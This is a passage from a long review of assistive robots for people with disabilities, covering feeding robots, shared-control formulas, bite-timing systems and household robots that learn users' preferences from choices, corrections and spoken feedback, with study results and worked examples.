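| Ko, mouth joystick | 1:41 | 78% | 2 | 19 | A |

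People without disabilities take 18 to 30 seconds per bite. In a video of Schrenk eating lunch, a caregiver brought him each bite in one to three seconds and had the next one ready when he finished chewing, about 15 seconds later.

The robot's slowness explains only part of the gap; the users' control methods also made a large difference. P1, who controlled his phone by voice, couldn't send the arm away until he had finished chewing and the conversation had paused. He typically needed 22 seconds to select a piece of food, while people who touched the screen needed about six. If a robot requires the same number of decisions from everyone, some users will therefore need much more time than others.

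The fork's success rate depended heavily on the food. It picked up all 13 pieces of P4's grilled chicken but only 4 of 12 pieces of P2's pasta. Nanavati and colleagues treat an 80% success rate as good enough for practical use. That figure comes from an earlier study in the same laboratory, *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), whose participants said they would tolerate failed pick-ups about 30% of the time. Nanavati and colleagues got 80% by reanalysing those answers with a different kind of average, so it is only a rough target.

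P3 gave the robot an F, although he had the fastest bites. He can sometimes feed himself with his own tool, which already does much of what the robot does, but he thought the robot would help people who can't feed themselves. P4, who never feeds himself, gave it an A+ even though pop-ups on his phone kept interrupting the app. Most users felt more independent with the robot than with a caregiver, and more in control of what they ate and when. However, researchers were in the room and stepped in 24 times over the six meals.

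### Ten meals at home

Ko then used the robot at home for five days and fed himself ten meals, some in his wheelchair and some in bed. The University of Washington's account quotes him on "little variables that you don't think about", such as a heavy robot tilting a table or poor light interfering with the face detector. Before each meal, he checked the arm's stored positions and adjusted them to the room.

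The face detector caused particular trouble because it sometimes mistook reflections on Ko's forehead for a face. Once, he had a caregiver put a cap on his head to stop the reflections. When the light was bad, he did not want the robot approaching his eyes by itself, so he steered the fork from the resting position to his mouth, which took many separate movements. He then changed the resting position so that turning a single joint would swing the fork to his mouth, and from then on he needed only one button. The designers had not anticipated this use of the setting, but it was possible because they had given him full control over where the arm stopped.

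Ko did not want to control everything. When the researchers showed him how the robot represents obstacles around it and discussed letting him edit this, he told them to "totally automate that". He did strongly prefer that the fork come from below his eyeline, but no combination of settings achieved this.

Before the trial he set himself five aims. He managed to eat dinner while watching television, to eat dinner with a caregiver, and to eat while a caregiver did other work. He failed at the other two, eating breakfast while working and eating a snack while working. He types by dictation, so he can't type while chewing, and he can't read while watching the robot. He thought he could have managed with a plate beside him all day and a bite every half hour, but he didn't want to keep the researchers waiting.

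His view of these aims also changed during the week, and he decided eating was worth his full attention. A robot designed around his original aims would have kept trying to make meals less noticeable.

An occupational therapist judged that the robot had moved Ko from "dependent" at meals to needing only "supervision". His daily use of it would depend partly on his caregivers. One thought the robot could not yet handle enough of the foods he likes. Ko expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if setup took too long, and he thought that would be reasonable.

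### Changing the robot by talking to it

Ko could adjust only what was in the settings menu. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) let users ask for changes in their own words, spoken or typed. They first showed videos of a feeding robot to 21 people who need help with eating and asked what they would want from it. The answers contained 46 types of request, and people often wanted opposite things. One wanted the robot to go as fast as it could until it neared the head, while another has a breathing tube in the throat and has to eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during social meals, but another said that pressing a switch and then waiting felt like losing control. Some expected their needs to change with their energy through the day or as their illness progressed.

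By Jenamani and colleagues' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for the Washington robot. It stores each of the robot's skills as a branching set of steps with adjustable settings. A request such as "Feed me as fast as you can" goes through four stages:

1. A large language model turns the request into specific changes to the steps or settings.
2. Conventional software checks that those steps and settings exist. If they don't, the model gets up to three more tries.
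3. The software then checks that each new value lies within a range chosen in advance, such as low, medium or high speed. The model can add only three kinds of step: a pause, a wait for a gesture and a retreat. A retreat can start only from a limited set of positions that the team has tested.
4. The model tells the user in plain language what has changed.

These limits can block a dangerous change, but they can't detect a safe change that the user didn't want. Aimee Whitneck, who has multiple sclerosis and tested the system at home, asked to use a button to finish taking a sip. The model also applied the button to the fork and the mouth wiper, which was within the safety limits. The reply listed all three tools, and after several questions Whitneck corrected the error by specifying a setting for each one. A language model also writes the explanations, so they could be wrong about what the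 robot will do.

Whitneck and Benjamin Howe, who has a spinal cord injury, each ate three meals at home with FEAST. The fork picked up food in 89% of attempts on average, and 93% of transfers to the mouth succeeded. Researchers intervened 18 times, mostly because of faults in the hardware or the web interface. Howe created a new gesture for meals with company, holding his mouth open for a while, so that talking would not trigger the fork. Whitneck, whose companion sat directly across from the robot, told the arm to retract after every bite.

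The robot had no settings for some of what Whitneck wanted. Whitneck wanted more ranch dressing on the potato wedges than on the chicken, but the robot had only one setting for dipping, so Whitneck had to keep changing it between bites. At dinner with company, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before starting the next bite, then spent the meal watching the countdown while trying to talk, and planned a much longer wait next time. The safety check would block that request if this timer has the same 100-second maximum as another of FEAST's timers.

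Whitneck also found it tiring to work out a full set of requests for each new situation and suggested that the system propose a starting point. A robot could learn that starting point from feedback. *Coloring Between the Lines* (2025) tested this approach online with 60 people. Both of FEAST's home testers had helped to develop it and are co-authors of the paper, so they probably found it easier to use than a new user would. An occupational therapist who had not worked on FEAST invented ten scenarios and preferred the personalised robot in all of them, though a therapist's preferences may differ from those of someone who depends on a robot to eat.

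### When the robot guesses the wrong target

With the Washington robot, control passes back and forth between the user and the software. In shared autonomy, the two act at the same time. A simple version blends their commands:

movement = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share of control, α, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Designers often increase α as the robot's prediction of what the user is reaching for becomes more certain.

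Suppose a man is steering a fork over a plate that has a strawberry on the left and a piece of melon on the right. He wants the strawberry, but his hand is weak and his joystick command amounts to only 2 centimetres a second to the left. The robot's own command is always 4 centimetres a second towards its guess, and α is 0.5. If the robot guesses the strawberry, the help is useful:

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 centimetres a second to the left

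If it guesses the melon, its command points the other way:

0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1

The fork now moves right at 1 centimetre a second while he pushes left. Reducing α to 0.25 would move the fork left, but at only half a centimetre a second, a quarter of the speed he would manage alone. Whenever α is above one-third, the fork moves against him. Someone with a stronger hand, who could command 6 centimetres a second, would still move it left at α = 0.5. The formula therefore gives the least control to people with the weakest movements, who are the people it is meant to help most.

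One remedy is for the robot to stay uncertain, as it does in the assistance game. If it thinks the melon is 60% likely and the strawberry 40%, it can average its two commands:

0.6 × (−4) + 0.4 × 4 = −0.8

When this is blended equally with his push, the fork moves left at 0.6 centimetres a second, so his command still sets the direction. The robot also needs to infer what he wants from his push, not from where the fork ends up. Otherwise, it would treat its own pull towards the melon as evidence that he wants melon.

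The software can also propose a movement and leave the user to carry it out. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, tested this with 24 wheelchair users at a trade fair in Düsseldorf, nearly all of whom had limited or no use of their arms and hands. The participants used a robot arm to move objects from a shelf to a basket. The software worked out useful directions of movement and showed them as arrows in smart glasses. The user moved the arm along an arrow or switched to another one, using head movements, a joystick or buttons.

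Everyone completed the task, though most people found the system strenuous at first. When no arrow matched what they wanted to do, they distrusted the suggestions, and the task often became harder to finish. Several wanted to steer manually, which the study didn't allow. They also wanted the system to show which object it was aiming for. In the fork example, this would let the man see that the robot was heading for the melon before it pulled him off course.

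Goldau and colleagues also asked participants how much automation they wanted, on a scale where 10 meant a completely autonomous robot. The most common answer was 5, and nobody chose the highest levels. They had just used a shared-control system but had not tried a fully automatic one, so their answers are better evidence of what they valued than of what they would choose after using both.

### Timing a bite

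People rarely think about exactly when to take the next bite, but a feeding robot needs some way to decide. Many research systems wait for the user to open their mouth. This signal is clear in a silent room but poor during a conversation, because people also open their mouths to talk.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) times bites by cues that caregivers often use. The user wears a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat, which pick up head movements, chewing and talking. From each second of data, a model trained on 14 people without impairments predicts how long it will be until the next bite. The user sets a threshold for how assertive the robot should be. With a threshold of 6 seconds, the robot moves the fork forward if the predicted wait is 4 seconds and stops it if the predicted wait is 8. The system keeps updating its prediction, so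 the fork can stop partway if the user starts to speak.

The predictions are fairly rough, off by 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 3.3 seconds for a program that always guessed the average time. Even so, the system did well in a test with 15 people without impairments, who were strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement. They compared it with a robot that brought a bite every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouths. The table shows how many people found each method's timing appropriate.

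| Method | Eating alone | Eating in company |
|---|---|---|
| Every 45 seconds | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Open mouth | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| WAFFLE | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

WAFFLE came first in 87% of participants' rankings for eating alone and 67% for eating in company. The fixed timer was rated much better in company than alone, perhaps because a long wait matters less when there is someone to talk to. One participant found the timer easier to anticipate, and another said WAFFLE was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk". Everyone in this test had to use the same middle setting for assertiveness.

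Two people with motor impairments then tried WAFFLE at home. One chose the least assertive level and the other chose the most assertive, and both liked the result. A setting halfway between them might have suited neither. The woman who chose the most assertive level thought the robot timed bites far better than her caregivers, some of whom offer food while she is still chewing or talking to someone.

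In the first test, the robot had also sometimes stopped as the fork came close, because the system misinterpreted people opening their mouths to receive the food. Padmanabha and colleagues therefore made the robot complete its approach once the fork was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This solved the problem, but turning away or starting to speak no longer stops the fork within that distance. A user who changes their mind at that point has to rely on the robot's other safeguards.

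### Eating with other people

Company changes both when people want a bite and how they want to control a feeding robot. In a study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit alone and with a caregiver. They preferred voice commands when alone and a web page in company, where speaking to a robot can interrupt the conversation. They also seemed to feel safer with a slower arm in company, when they were paying it less attention, but this result was not statistically significant.

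For *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) asked six people with disabilities to design their ideal robot for eating out. Participants described scenes aloud, and an AI tool drew them as storyboards of a family dinner, a brunch with friends or a business meal. One participant said she often takes her restaurant food home and just has a drink while her friends eat. A meal like hers doesn't register as a failure on the usual measures of a feeding robot, such as bites picked up and seconds per bite, because there are no bites to count.

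The participants wanted something like an attentive waiter. The robot would accept several kinds of command, respond unobtrusively and suit its behavior to the occasion. It would also do more than feed the user, and adapt to the relationships between the people at the table while still putting the user first. The participants were describing an imagined robot, so their wishes don't show what would work in a real restaurant. But they suggest that a robot can deliver every bite on time and still spoil the meal, for instance by interrupting a toast to announce that the food is ready.

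Adapting to other people may conflict with putting the user first. If a friend at the table dislikes the arm moving between them, the robot could retract it after every bite, as Whitneck's did, but the user would wait longer for food. Retracting automatically, rather than when the user asks, would take away her choice about whether her friend's comfort is worth the wait.

### More automation or more control

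The strongest practical argument for automation is that manual control takes so much effort. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study had a robot arm with no automatic features, and estimated that he would need about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit with it and bring it to his mouth. Trials with the researchers' robot averaged a minute and a half.

The study also compared versions of the robot with smaller differences in autonomy. In the least autonomous version, users chose the angle at which the fork entered the food, the angle at which it approached their mouth, and when it approached. In each of three other versions, the robot made one of these decisions. The researchers also staged errors to show what could go wrong. They tested the versions with the same ten people and showed videos of the robot to eight others online.

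The study found no statistically significant preference for any version. With so few participants, this doesn't prove that users are indifferent. Automating a single decision also didn't noticeably reduce the effort. The clearest difference was that the six people with more severe limitations gave higher ratings on the questions about control, effort and daily use than the four with milder ones. P3 in the later Washington study fits this pattern, since he could already feed himself at times and saw little to gain from the robot.

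The participants' comments are more informative than the averages. One man wanted to give a single command, control the speed himself, and leave every other decision to the robot. Another preferred the robot to run automatically until something went wrong, then ask him how to proceed. These wishes are hard to place on a single scale from manual to automatic, because people want control over some decisions and would gladly give up others.

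WAFFLE also shows that automation doesn't have to reduce control. When eating alone, people felt about as much in control with it as when they signalled each bite by opening their mouth, and they reported less physical effort. But in FEAST, Whitneck's automatic timer made a sociable dinner more work. The effect of automation seems to depend on whether the robot responds to the user while it acts and how easily the user can stop it.

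One reason to give users control is that robots make errors, which users can often correct if the robot lets them. Another is that people value feeding themselves. Ko said that eating with the robot would take him three times as long, but that he wouldn't be frustrated while he ate. He accepted the slower meal at dinner, when he was eating for pleasure, but found it much less appealing at breakfast, when he had work to do. His caregivers still fed him when he was in a hurry.

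On this evidence, a feeding robot should by default handle the movements that users find tedious, and let them choose the food, set the pace and stop the robot. Defaults matter most for people who have trouble changing them. Ko could spend part of a meal repositioning a robot arm, and Whitneck could question a language model until it got the settings right. Someone who has a memory impairment, or who can use only a single switch, may have to accept whatever the designers chose. None of these studies tested a robot with users whose main difficulty was cognitive.

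## Kitchen and tidying robots that learn household preferences

People who tested feeding robots could usually say what they wanted changed, even when the robot had no setting for it, but preferences about household chores are harder to put into words. Most people can see that someone has loaded their dishwasher wrongly, but few could write down the rules they follow, and a robot needs something like those rules to decide where the next plate goes. In a Carnegie Mellon University doctoral thesis, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, Newman (2024) notes that people argue at length online about dishwashers, even though many manufacturers print loading advice in the manual. Every household also owns things that no designer could have listed in advance, such as Newman's example of a set of expensive crystal glasses received as a wedding present.

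Researchers have therefore looked for ways people can convey their preferences more easily than by listing rules. A robot can learn from people's choices between two options, their physical corrections, their examples of where things go, or their comments on its work.

### Asking in advance or watching in place

Newman separates preferences that people state in the abstract, for instance by choosing between two videos, from preferences they show while doing the chore. He argues for the second kind because answering abstract questions is extra work, people may choose differently during the actual chore, and their wishes can change as the robot does more of it.

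He also found that what a robot learns from a group may transfer poorly to a new person. He trained a model on recordings of people steering a robot arm in a simple eating task, and it learned to recognise what they were doing from their eye and joystick movements. But its accuracy varied widely among people who were not in the training data.

*DegustaBot* (Newman, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a vision-language model could learn each person's preferences for setting a table. In the study, 199 people in the United States each set five virtual tables, using 125 pictures of plates, cups and cutlery. The model was given up to four of a person's tables and predicted another. It picked exactly the right object about 9% of the time with four examples, and about 4% with none.

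It did better at layout. Newman's thesis compares how often each method came within a set distance of the layout the person had made:

| Method | Layouts within the set distance |
|---|---|
| The same person, restoring a layout the software had disturbed | 79% |
| Copying one of the person's other tables | 59% |
| Best AI method | 48% |
| A stranger who had seen four examples | 43% |

The AI did about as well as a stranger, and both did worse than a method that repeated an old layout, though that method assumed perfect recognition of the objects. A robot that repeats yesterday's layout may be good enough for someone who likes the table arranged the same way every day.

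The distance measure is doubtful because a robot can score well on it and still set a table that looks wrong to its owner. Within this distance, 30% of people accepted layouts in which the objects had moved at random, but 97% accepted layouts in which they had moved in a structured way.

### Choosing between two options

A simple way to learn a preference is to show someone two results and ask which is better. Most methods interpret the answer with the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a score, R, and turns the scores into a probability:

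P(she chooses A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

The probability that she chooses A depends only on the difference between the scores. If they are equal, she chooses A half the time. If A leads by 1 point, she chooses it 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead raises that to 95%. The model therefore predicts that people choose more consistently the more they care about the choice.

Suppose a robot shows a woman pictures of two loaded dishwashers, one packed full and one with the glasses spaced apart. It starts with two equally likely explanations of what she wants. If she mainly wants to run the machine less often, the packed load scores 2 and the spaced load 1. If she mainly wants to avoid breakages, the packed load scores 0 and the spaced load 2. She picks the spaced load. The probability of that choice under each explanation is:

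fewer runs: e^1 / (e^1 + e^2) = 0.27

fewer breakages: e^2 / (e^2 + e^0) = 0.88

By Bayes' rule, the probability that she mainly wants to avoid breakages rises from 0.5 to:

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.77

A second answer of the same kind would raise it to about 0.91. Real systems have to consider far more than two explanations, because the score is usually a weighted sum of several features, such as speed and distance, and any combination of weights is possible. Each answer rules out only some of these combinations. A robot that asks about every pair among m options needs m(m − 1)/2 questions, which is 45 for ten options and 190 for twenty.

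### Correcting the robot as it works

With corrections, the user has nothing to do until the robot gets something wrong. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, begin with a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. Someone worried about breaking the mug pushes the arm down. A conventional arm gives way, then returns to its planned path as soon as she lets go, so she has to keep pushing. Their robot instead treats the push as evidence that its goal was wrong:

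1. The push moves the arm off its planned path.
2. The software spreads that change smoothly along the path, which gives an estimate of the path she wants.
3. It compares the two paths on each feature it tracks, such as height or speed, and adjusts the weight of that feature in its reward function.
4. It plans the rest of the movement with the new weights.

The adjustment in step 3 is:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total on her path − feature total on the robot's path)

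Here α sets how much the robot learns from each push. Suppose the robot adds up the mug's height at ten points. Its planned path stays at 40 centimetres, for a total of 400, and the path it infers from her push totals 300. If α is 0.01 and the weight on height was 0, the new weight is 0.01 × (300 − 400) = −1. Higher paths now score worse, so the robot carries the mug lower for the rest of the trip. The weight stops changing once her path and the robot's have the same total.

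The rule assumes that people are more likely to push the arm towards paths they would score highly, which is much like Bradley and Terry's assumption. To react in real time, the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights, so it has no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It also never asks questions to learn more.

Ten people with technical backgrounds at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the arm. Depending on the task, it tilted a cup, carried it too high, or moved it over a laptop, and participants pushed the arm to correct it. They pushed less hard and for less time than with a conventional arm, and the cup's path came closer to the target. They rated how well the robot understood them at 5.1 out of 7, compared with 1.7 for the conventional arm, but did not find it any more predictable. The researchers had shown them beforehand which movement to aim for, so the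 experiment tested whether people can communicate a known goal and left open whether they would end up with a robot that suited them. The robot also took only two features into account in each task, its speed and the one that needed correcting.

A robot with the wrong list of features can learn something the user never meant. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a woman pushes the robot's arm away because it is too close to her. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot learns to move closer to the table. The paper proposes that the robot check how well its features explain a push, and learn little from a push they explain badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies this method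 to a user who wants a mug kept upright, when the robot tracks only distance from the table. A robot that learns fully from every push picks up false weights and swings back and forth. A robot that learns little from badly explained pushes mostly avoids this, but neither robot learns to keep the mug upright.

### A misplaced plate

Newman applies a similar rule to loading a dishwasher. The person picks an item, the robot puts it somewhere, and the person moves it if the place is wrong. In the simplest version, the robot keeps a table of scores for each item in each place. After a correction, it subtracts α from the score for the place it chose and adds α to the score for the person's choice. Say a glass bowl scores 0.2 on the top rack and 0.1 on the bottom, and α is 0.5. The robot puts it on top and the person moves it down. The scores become −0.3 for the top and 0.6 for the bottom, so next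 time the robot puts the bowl on the bottom.

Learning every score this way would take many corrections, so Newman first trained a larger AI model on 1,000 simulated preferences to estimate starting scores from the user's first few actions. Before any further learning, the model chose the right place 77.1% of the time with five items and five places, 67.3% with ten of each, and 41.2% with 25 of each. Over 20 rounds of corrections, the robot improved about as much as it did when Newman retrained the whole model between rounds. With 25 items and 25 places, each update takes about 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for retraining, so the user doesn't have to wait for the robot to finish computing.

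All of these users were simulated, and they corrected every mistake at once. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), the published version of this work, leaves tests with real people to future work. Many people who need help with a dishwasher cannot bend down to move a plate, and pushing a robot arm also takes strength. A caregiver could make the corrections, but the robot would then learn the caregiver's preferences.

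Newman also tried describing items by qualities such as material and shape, so that a correction to a glass bowl would also apply to a glass mug. This improved results on new items when the simulated user's preferences followed those qualities, and worsened them when they did not. For example, software that records the wedding crystal only as glass will wash it with the tumblers.

### Examples turned into rules

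A language model can sometimes work out a rule that people find hard to state. *TidyBot* (2023) introduced an early version of this idea, in which the user gives a handful of examples, the model summarises them as a general rule, and the robot applies the rule to objects it has not seen before. The survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023) describes an example in which the model was told that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, and produced the rule "lighter-colored clothes go in the drawer". In real-world tests, a robot using the method put away 85.0% of the objects.

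The user can read and correct the rule, which is harder with a table of weights. But the same examples often fit several rules. If the yellow shirts are T-shirts and the dark shirts hanging in the closet are for work, the real rule may be that casual clothes go in the drawer. A robot that sorts by colour would handle these shirts correctly but wrongly put a white dress shirt in the drawer.

Later systems differ mainly in where they get their examples and what they do when they run out of them. *RoboTidy* (2025) needs no input from the user. It scans the containers in front of it and uses a language model to infer the sorting rules from what each one holds. This saves the user effort, but it assumes that things are already where the user wants them. In a home with caregivers, things may instead be where the last caregiver on shift could reach.

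*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a system that uses a small model of one user's placements and calls a language model only when the small model's uncertainty is high. The system also learns when to leave an object out of the arrangement. This matters for a user who keeps her pills on the counter because she forgets them when they are in a cupboard, since a robot that treats every loose object as mess would put them away.

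The household agent in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) searches a memory of the user's preferences and asks when a request is unclear. Its instructions require it to ask whenever a request contains a word such as "favorite" or "my". Taken literally, this rule means that someone who asks for "my mug" every morning will get a question each time. An agent using the assistance-game calculation described earlier, which weighs the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, would stop asking once the answer was clear.

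*When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) argues that a robot should personalise its search for things that move around and rely on common knowledge for things that nearly everyone keeps in the same place. Milk is usually in the fridge, for example, but reading glasses could be anywhere. *EgoAsk* (2026) includes ownership and emotional value among the things a household robot has to learn about objects. A camera can't see these however long it watches, so an owner would probably have to tell the robot that their wedding crystal is special to them.

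### Spoken feedback from people with paralysis

Spoken feedback on a robot's work takes little physical effort and lets people explain why they disliked something. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, by Shankar, Ding and Gao at the University of Pittsburgh, compares spoken feedback with two more structured methods. Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis took part, seven women and three men, with an average age of 45. They had severe physical impairments but scored close to the maximum on a standard measure of communication and social cognition.

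The participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal in a wheelchair-accessible kitchen. Each person then used all three methods, in random order, to set the robot's speed, notifications and stopping distance.

| Method | What participants did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s |
| Pairwise choices | Chose between pairs of robot behaviours | Stopped at 30 min |
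| Open feedback | Spoke or typed comments on each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s |

Full pairwise questioning required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to avoid extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken nearly two hours. Their comments in the open-feedback method ranged from 4 to 226 words and averaged 73.

Participants reported less workload with open feedback than with pairwise choices on every part of a standard workload questionnaire. The comparison between open feedback and the settings questionnaire was much closer. Open feedback took two minutes longer but felt less mentally and physically demanding. Average effort and frustration were slightly higher with open feedback, which Shankar and colleagues attributed to one participant who was still exhausted from the pairwise questions.

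This is a strong case against asking about every pair, but few designers would do that with tired users. Some methods choose only the most informative pairs. Shankar and colleagues believe these methods still ask too much, but they did not test one. They also argue that questionnaires become impractical because someone must write new questions for every ability the robot gains. This is plausible for a robot with dozens of settings, but their robot had three, and the questionnaire was the quickest method.

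### From a comment to a decision tree

A comment such as "that scared me, it's too fast!" does not tell the robot when to slow down, or whether it should slow down everywhere. In early trials, a language model that turned comments directly into rules made serious logical errors. Shankar and colleagues therefore split the work into stages:

1. A language model takes one phase of the task at a time and sorts the user's comments and background into categories from the framework that occupational therapists use, such as physical limitations, surroundings and habits.
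2. The model writes down what it infers the user wants, as a default, any exceptions, and a reason for each. For example, the robot should normally stop at a medium distance, but farther away when it approaches from the side, because the user said this felt intrusive.
3. The model turns these statements into a decision tree for each setting, made of yes-or-no questions. In this case, the tree asks whether the robot is approaching from the side. If yes, the distance is high, and if no, it is medium.
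4. The system repeats the process ten times, and a language model from a different company scores the results. It checks that each question concerns one thing the robot can observe, that the yes and no branches are distinct, and that every path ends in a valid setting. If none of the ten versions is perfect, the system stops and refers the case to a person.

The last check covers only the form of the tree, so a tree that slows the robot down in the wrong place can still get a full score. To check the content, two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences and found every one correctly represented in the trees. Three occupational therapists, with six years' experience on average, rated the reasoning that led to those preferences. They deducted points for misused terms and because the model did not predict needs from a diagnosis before the user mentioned them.

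The same therapists then rated the finished rules for safety and for fit with what the user had said. Their ratings were high, and all three were within one point of each other in 90% of cases. The 90% figure measures only how closely the therapists agreed. The participants also rated the rules made from their own comments, and mostly found the settings appropriate and said they would be willing to use the robot.

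The study does not show how well a robot following the rules would behave. Participants judged videos of an arm worked by a hidden human operator, and they later reviewed the rules without trying a robot that followed them. A user who approves of "high" distance on paper may find that the robot in her kitchen stops too far away for her to reach the plate. The study also did not compare these rules with rules built from the questionnaire or from pairwise choices, partly because nobody had finished the pairwise questions.

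### Questions whose results people can see

The exhausted participants in Pittsburgh compared options from a fixed list. A robot can instead choose each question based on earlier answers, but the most informative questions can discourage the user. *Improving through Interaction*, by Dennler, Shi and colleagues, explains that to learn as much as possible, the robot offers options it currently scores as equal, so that the user's choice breaks the tie. Suppose it has learned that a man likes a cup handed to him slowly and at a low height. It might now offer one handover that is slow but too high, and another that is low but too fast. His choice shows which fault he minds more, but he dislikes both. The options stay mediocre even as the robot's estimate improves, so to him it seems to have learned nothing.

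CMA-ES, a standard search method, has the opposite weakness. It generates new options near the ones the user ranked highest, so the options improve but are often too alike to rank. Dennler and colleagues combine the two approaches in CMA-ES-IG, which generates many options around the current favourites, sorts them into clusters, and shows the user the middle option from each cluster. The options improve from round to round and are still easy to tell apart.

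Fourteen university students used all three methods to teach a robot arm how to hand over a marker, a cup or a spoon, and a small tabletop robot how to express emotions. In each round they ranked three movements.

| Method | Seemed to adapt (0–8) | Easy to use (0–8) | Average rank (2 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Most informative questions | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

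In simulations with only four features, as in the handover task, the students' favourite method, CMA-ES-IG, recovered the user's preferences slightly less accurately than asking the most informative questions did. It was more accurate with 16 or 32 features. Dennler and colleagues could not measure accuracy with the students, since nobody knows a real person's true weights. A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if it keeps people answering. Someone who tires quickly can also stop at any round and keep a reasonable result. But each round took almost half a minute to watch, because it showed three nine-second handovers. The students also ranked the handovers by dragging boxes on a screen, which many people with paralysis cannot do.

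### One reward model for a group of users

All these methods try to fit a robot to one person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes sorting users into a few groups and giving each group a shared reward model, for two reasons. In the United States, makers of powered exoskeletons for medical use must validate the software, analyse its risks and evaluate it clinically, and doing this for every customer's personal version would be very expensive. Each user also provides only a few judgments, some of them mistaken, and a model trained on so little data can be unstable.

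Users label short clips of the robot's movement as good or bad. The software then repeatedly assigns each user to the group whose reward model best fits their labels, and retrains each group's model, mainly on its own members' labels. The manufacturer chooses the number of groups.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated walking robots, with 30 simulated users who each labelled 50 or 100 clips. With three or five groups and no labelling mistakes, it served users better than either one model for everyone or a separate model for each user. The least satisfied 30% of users also did better under it, but still much worse than average. On a scale from 0 to 1, satisfaction with a one-legged robot averaged 0.77 overall and 0.59 among the least satisfied. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 0.47 and 0.17.

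Someone with unusual needs has to go into the group that fits her best, even if it fits poorly. In a group of ten, her labels make up about a tenth of the evidence, so however carefully she answers, she can barely change how the robot behaves. Adding groups would help her, but each new group means another model to validate and fewer labels for the other groups.

A tidying robot would probably not count as a medical device, and the main argument for grouping its users is the shortage of data. A shared model could give each user a starting point to correct, as in Newman's dishwasher. A user with unusual preferences would still have to make more corrections than others before the robot suited her.

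### Changes of mind, circles and slips

A person's preference for one robot setting can depend on another setting. Shankar and colleagues describe a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but hates a robot that is both fast and silent because it startles her. If the robot adds 1 point for speed and 1 for silence, the combination she hates gets the highest score. Designers who know to look for such combinations can fix this by adding a penalty for them.

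Circular preferences are harder to handle. A woman might prefer her mug on the low shelf rather than the hook because the shelf is easier to reach, on the hook rather than the counter because it looks tidier, and on the counter rather than the low shelf because she can see it there. No set of scores can represent all three preferences. The Bradley–Terry model would fit her answers best by scoring the three places equally, and would then predict that she chooses at random, although she answers the same way every time. A robot can avoid this by learning her preference for each pair separately, but then it has to ask about every pair, which is why the Pittsburgh study needed so many questions.

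A robot can better interpret a user's answers about where things go if it also has her reasons. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four: practical use of space, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. If a user cares most about easy reach when her shoulder hurts, her mug belongs on a low shelf on those days but may belong on a hook on others. Spoken feedback can capture this if she mentions it. A robot that only watches where she puts the mug has to infer the pattern, and it may not track whether her shoulder hurts.

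Preferences also change over time. The therapists in Pittsburgh pointed out that a user who gets used to the robot may want fewer notifications, but the decision trees don't change until she asks. Newman tested sudden changes by switching his simulated users to a new preference after ten rounds. His method lost less accuracy than the alternatives right after the switch, but with 25 items it recovered more slowly than a large model retrained between rounds.

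A robot that adapts quickly when the user changes her mind also adapts quickly when she makes a mistake. After the correction to the glass bowl, its scores were −0.3 for the top rack and 0.6 for the bottom. Suppose the robot later puts the bowl on the bottom rack, which is correct, and the user absent-mindedly moves it to the top. The same rule adds 0.5 to the top score and subtracts 0.5 from the bottom score, returning them to 0.2 and 0.1. The slip cancels her earlier correction, whatever the value of α. A robot that gave more weight to her older corrections would ignore the slip, but it would also be slower to accept a real change.

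The check for pushes that no known feature explains does not solve this problem, because many accidental pushes look like sensible corrections. If a woman knocks the arm upward while reaching for the sugar, the robot would expect the same movement from someone who wants the mug carried higher. Pooling the answers of many users can average out random mistakes, but a tremor or a weak left side may push the arm in the same direction every time. After an unexpected correction, the robot could finish the task as corrected and then ask whether the user wants it done that way from now on.

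## Rehabilitation robots, where comfort and recovery can conflict

A tidying robot can keep putting a woman's plates where she likes them for years, but therapists use rehabilitation robots to make patients need less help. After a stroke, for example, a robot can hold a weak arm and guide it through the same reaching movement many times. If the robot adds force whenever the arm falters, every reach is easy and accurate. But the patient may put in less effort, and many researchers think that effort helps restore movement.

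### Help that fades

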